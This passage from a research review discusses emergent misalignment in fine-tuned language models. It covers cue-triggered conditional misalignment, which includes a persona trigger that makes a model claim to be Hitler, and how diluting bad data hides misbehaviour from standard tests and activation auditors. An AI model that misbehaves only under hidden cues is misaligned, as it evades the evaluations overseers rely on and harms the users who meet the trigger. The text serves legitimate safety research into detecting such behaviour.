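This seems to contradict the code experiment, where even a little chat data almost eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions, but the harmful data differed in format. Insecure code looks nothing like chat, so a model can easily learn to misbehave only around code. Bad advice is a kind of chat, so the harmful examples resemble both the added conversations and the test questions, and a model has fewer cues to tell them apart. This fits the finding that misalignment spreads mostly to prompts resembling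 the harmful data. The models and proportions also differed, so format may not be the whole explanation.

Good data that covers the same situations as the bad data should therefore work better. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice mixed with harmless chat. Epifano then either deleted a quarter of the bad examples or replaced them with corrected answers to the same questions. Correction reduced misalignment more than deletion. For a model that was already misaligned, a short round of training on corrections also worked better than the same amount of training on general chat. Corrections to other medical questions worked about as well as corrections to the original ones.

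That last result is encouraging because a developer might only need to know which subject the bad examples came from. But it doesn't show whether corrections remove conditional misalignment, since a model can improve on unrelated questions and still misbehave when a question resembles its harmful training data.

A developer can also choose good data for its effect on the model. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér et al., 2025) tested mixing in examples to which an aligned model assigned a high probability and a misaligned model a low one. Many of the highest-ranked examples were refusals. This method was the most effective defence tested in the paper, but Dubiński and colleagues warn that it still relies on mixing in good data and could leave conditional misalignment behind.

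### Whether the good data teaches the condition

Models can learn to misbehave mostly in response to a particular cue, even without good examples to contrast with the bad ones. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three models only on bad medical advice, with every prompt asking for the answer to be enclosed in a particular pair of tags. When test questions included this request, 12.2 to 22.8 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 1 percent when they did not. Adding good medical examples without tags to the training data made little difference to either result.

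The cue also didn't have to be exact. A reworded request for tags still produced misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time. In another version, every training prompt told the model to begin with "it looks like a duck", and asking for "it quacks like a duck" instead worked at least as well. The models had apparently learned something about the meaning of the request, not just its wording.

So a model can learn the condition from a cue that all the bad examples share. The good examples may come from its earlier training, since all three models behaved well before the fine-tuning. But the misalignment isn't always limited to prompts with that cue. With risky financial advice, Qwen's misalignment rate was 40 percent with the request for tags and 16 percent without it. Insecure code also has an obvious cue, yet GPT-4o trained on it alone gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of ordinary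 questions and 65 percent of questions that suggested coding. Adding chat data suppressed the misalignment on ordinary questions.

Conditional misalignment also appears in the educational control, in which users ask for insecure code as teaching material. GPT-4.1 trained on that data looked aligned on the standard questions, but 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt said the user was preparing class materials. This prompt had almost no effect on models trained on secure code, and GPT-4o trained on the educational data gave only 0.3 percent misaligned answers. A harmless reason for bad behaviour in the training data can therefore limit how far the behaviour spreads without fully preventing it.

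### Spreading the same amount of bad data

Nadaf kept the amount of bad data fixed at about 230,000 tokens and varied the number of domains it came from. Some models trained on a single domain, and others trained on equal parts of insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Every domain supplied bad examples, so no domain in the fine-tuning data demonstrated good behavior.

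The main measurement was how likely the model found certain fixed answers, rather than how often it wrote bad ones. For each of 52 test questions, Nadaf had misaligned answers and aligned answers of similar length. The log-probability margin is

margin = log *p*(misaligned answer) − log *p*(aligned answer)

where *p* is the probability that the model would write exactly that text. The unit is the nat, which is what natural logarithms give. Before the experiment, Nadaf chose the first term as the primary measure, so the main result concerns how much more likely the misaligned answers became after training.

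Two comparisons help interpret the four-domain model's result. For the first, Nadaf trained four models separately, each on one domain's quarter of the data, then added up their weight changes with no further training. If bad lessons simply accumulate in the weights, this merged model should behave like the model trained on all four domains together. The second comparison is a model trained on the same amount of harmless data from four domains, including secure code and good medical advice.

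| Training | Rise for misaligned answers (nats) | Rise for aligned answers (nats) | Rise in the margin (nats) | Answers judged misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data, four domains together | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 | 26.9% |
| Merge of four separate models | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 | – |
| Harmless data, four domains | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 | 1.0% |

Harmless control data produced about 90 percent of the 128.2-nat rise, so most of the rise isn't evidence that bad data spreads. Nadaf hasn't identified why fine-tuning has this effect. It may be because the test answers came from other fine-tuned models, so that almost any fine-tuning makes their style more likely. The difference between the bad and harmless data is 13.0 nats, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 17.5, and the difference from the merge is almost the same at 12.6.

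Nadaf concludes that spreading bad data over more domains increases broad misalignment, but neither comparison establishes this. The harmless control shows that bad content matters when there are four domains. To show that it matters more with four domains than with one, we would also need a harmless single-domain model:

effect of spreading = (bad − harmless, four domains) − (bad − harmless, one domain)

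The experiment has no such model. Putting the whole budget into one bad domain raised the misaligned answers by an average of about 118 nats, about 10 nats less than spreading it over four domains. Some or all of that gap could come from variety itself, whether the data is good or bad.

The comparison with the merge has a different weakness, which is that the result reverses if we use the full margin instead of only the misaligned answers. The four-domain model is then about 9 nats below the merge instead of 12.6 above it, because the aligned answers also became more likely, and they rose much less in the merge. The comparison with harmless data is more robust, since the bad data still scores about 6 nats higher on the full margin.

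### What a log-probability says about behaviour

A difference of 13 nats multiplies the probability of a particular answer by about 440,000. Suppose the answer is 100 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.2. The log-probability of the whole answer is then 100 × log 0.2, or about −161. Adding 13 raises it to −148, but the model would still practically never write that exact text. Spread evenly over the answer, the change makes each token only about 14 percent more likely.

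Log-probabilities can detect a shift that is too small to change what a model usually writes, but the size of the shift is a poor guide to how often the model will write something harmful. In the table, a rise of 115 nats corresponds to a misalignment rate of 1 percent, while a rise of 128 nats corresponds to 27 percent.

Nadaf also had another model judge the fine-tuned models' written answers. The gap between 26.9 and 1.0 percent is strong evidence that bad content, and not variety alone, makes the model misbehave. The evidence that the number of domains matters is much weaker. Single-domain models averaged 15.4 percent, and their difference from the four-domain model could easily be chance (p = 0.15). A model trained on only code and finance reached 41 percent, higher than the four-domain model, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more domains made things worse.

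### A condition or a character

The persona explanation does give a reason to expect that spreading harmful data across domains matters. Suppose the chance that a model has a fault confined to any one domain is 1 in 10, and the chance that it has a generally bad character is 1 in 100. Given only bad medical advice, a confined fault is 10 times as likely as a bad character. If the model gives bad advice in four domains, it has either four separate faults, which have a probability of 1 in 10,000, or one bad character, which is 100 times as likely. Nadaf makes a similar argument that each confined fault makes the explanation more complex, while a general fault adds the same complexity however many domains it covers.

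The measured effect is much weaker than this reasoning suggests. The 12.6-nat advantage over the merge was only about a quarter of the minimum Nadaf had set in advance for a meaningful effect. Combining finance and sports produced a smaller advantage, and the two pairs that included code produced none. The effect may be weak because a single domain already provides most of the evidence a model needs. Reducing a domain's data to a quarter of the budget changed the rise in misaligned answers by only a few nats.

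Variety in the training data can therefore make misbehavior either conditional or general. When the bad examples share a cue that the good examples lack, the model can learn to misbehave only when the cue is present. When bad examples appear in many contexts, a generally bad character explains them more simply than any single context does. The evidence for the conditional effect is considerably stronger, because it appears in several models' outputs. Nadaf warns that "dilution is not a defense", but uses "dilution" to mean spreading bad data over more topics, whereas Dubiński and colleagues use it to mean adding good data.

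Neither study combined the two changes. Researchers could put the same number of bad examples in one domain or four, add good examples from the same domains or different ones, and test every model with and without cues. If these explanations are right, models trained on bad data in one domain and good data in all the others should look safest on standard tests but still fail when a prompt resembles the bad domain.

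### Testing for misbehaviour that needs a cue

Adding more ordinary test questions is a poor way to find a failure that depends on a cue. Suppose the cue appears in one conversation in 1,000, and the model misbehaves in 22.3 percent of those conversations and never otherwise. That is the rate for GPT-4o in the mix with 20 percent insecure code. A test of 800 random conversations would then have an 84 percent chance of producing no misaligned answers. If all 800 contained the cue, about 178 answers should be misaligned.

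It can be hard to know which cue to test. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography and on much more ordinary data. They added an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, so that the strange answers would look requested. Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but they did so nearly every time when given the training instruction, and quite often when told to "never adopt any unexpected characters". A tester who didn't know the training data would be unlikely to try such a prompt.

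Developers have an advantage here because they can look at their own data. They can rewrite the standard alignment questions in the format of each major training source, such as code templates, tool logs or customer-service chats. A large difference in results between formats would be a warning even if the average looked good. For the coding agent, some tests should combine real tool output showing two failures with a user who is hoping for good news.

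Examining a model's activations can also help find a cue. Minder and colleagues compared the activations of original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For example, words such as "stocks" and "risk" appeared for a model trained on risky financial advice. An AI auditor given these clues identified the broad purpose of the training in 91 percent of cases, compared with 39 percent for an auditor that could only question the models, even when it could ask 50 questions.

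Dilution weakens this method too. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into training on false facts, even one part web text to ten parts false-fact documents greatly reduced the clues, and when the two were mixed equally, the auditors usually failed. In the diluted bad-advice models, enough clues remained that the auditor with access to the clues still had an advantage.
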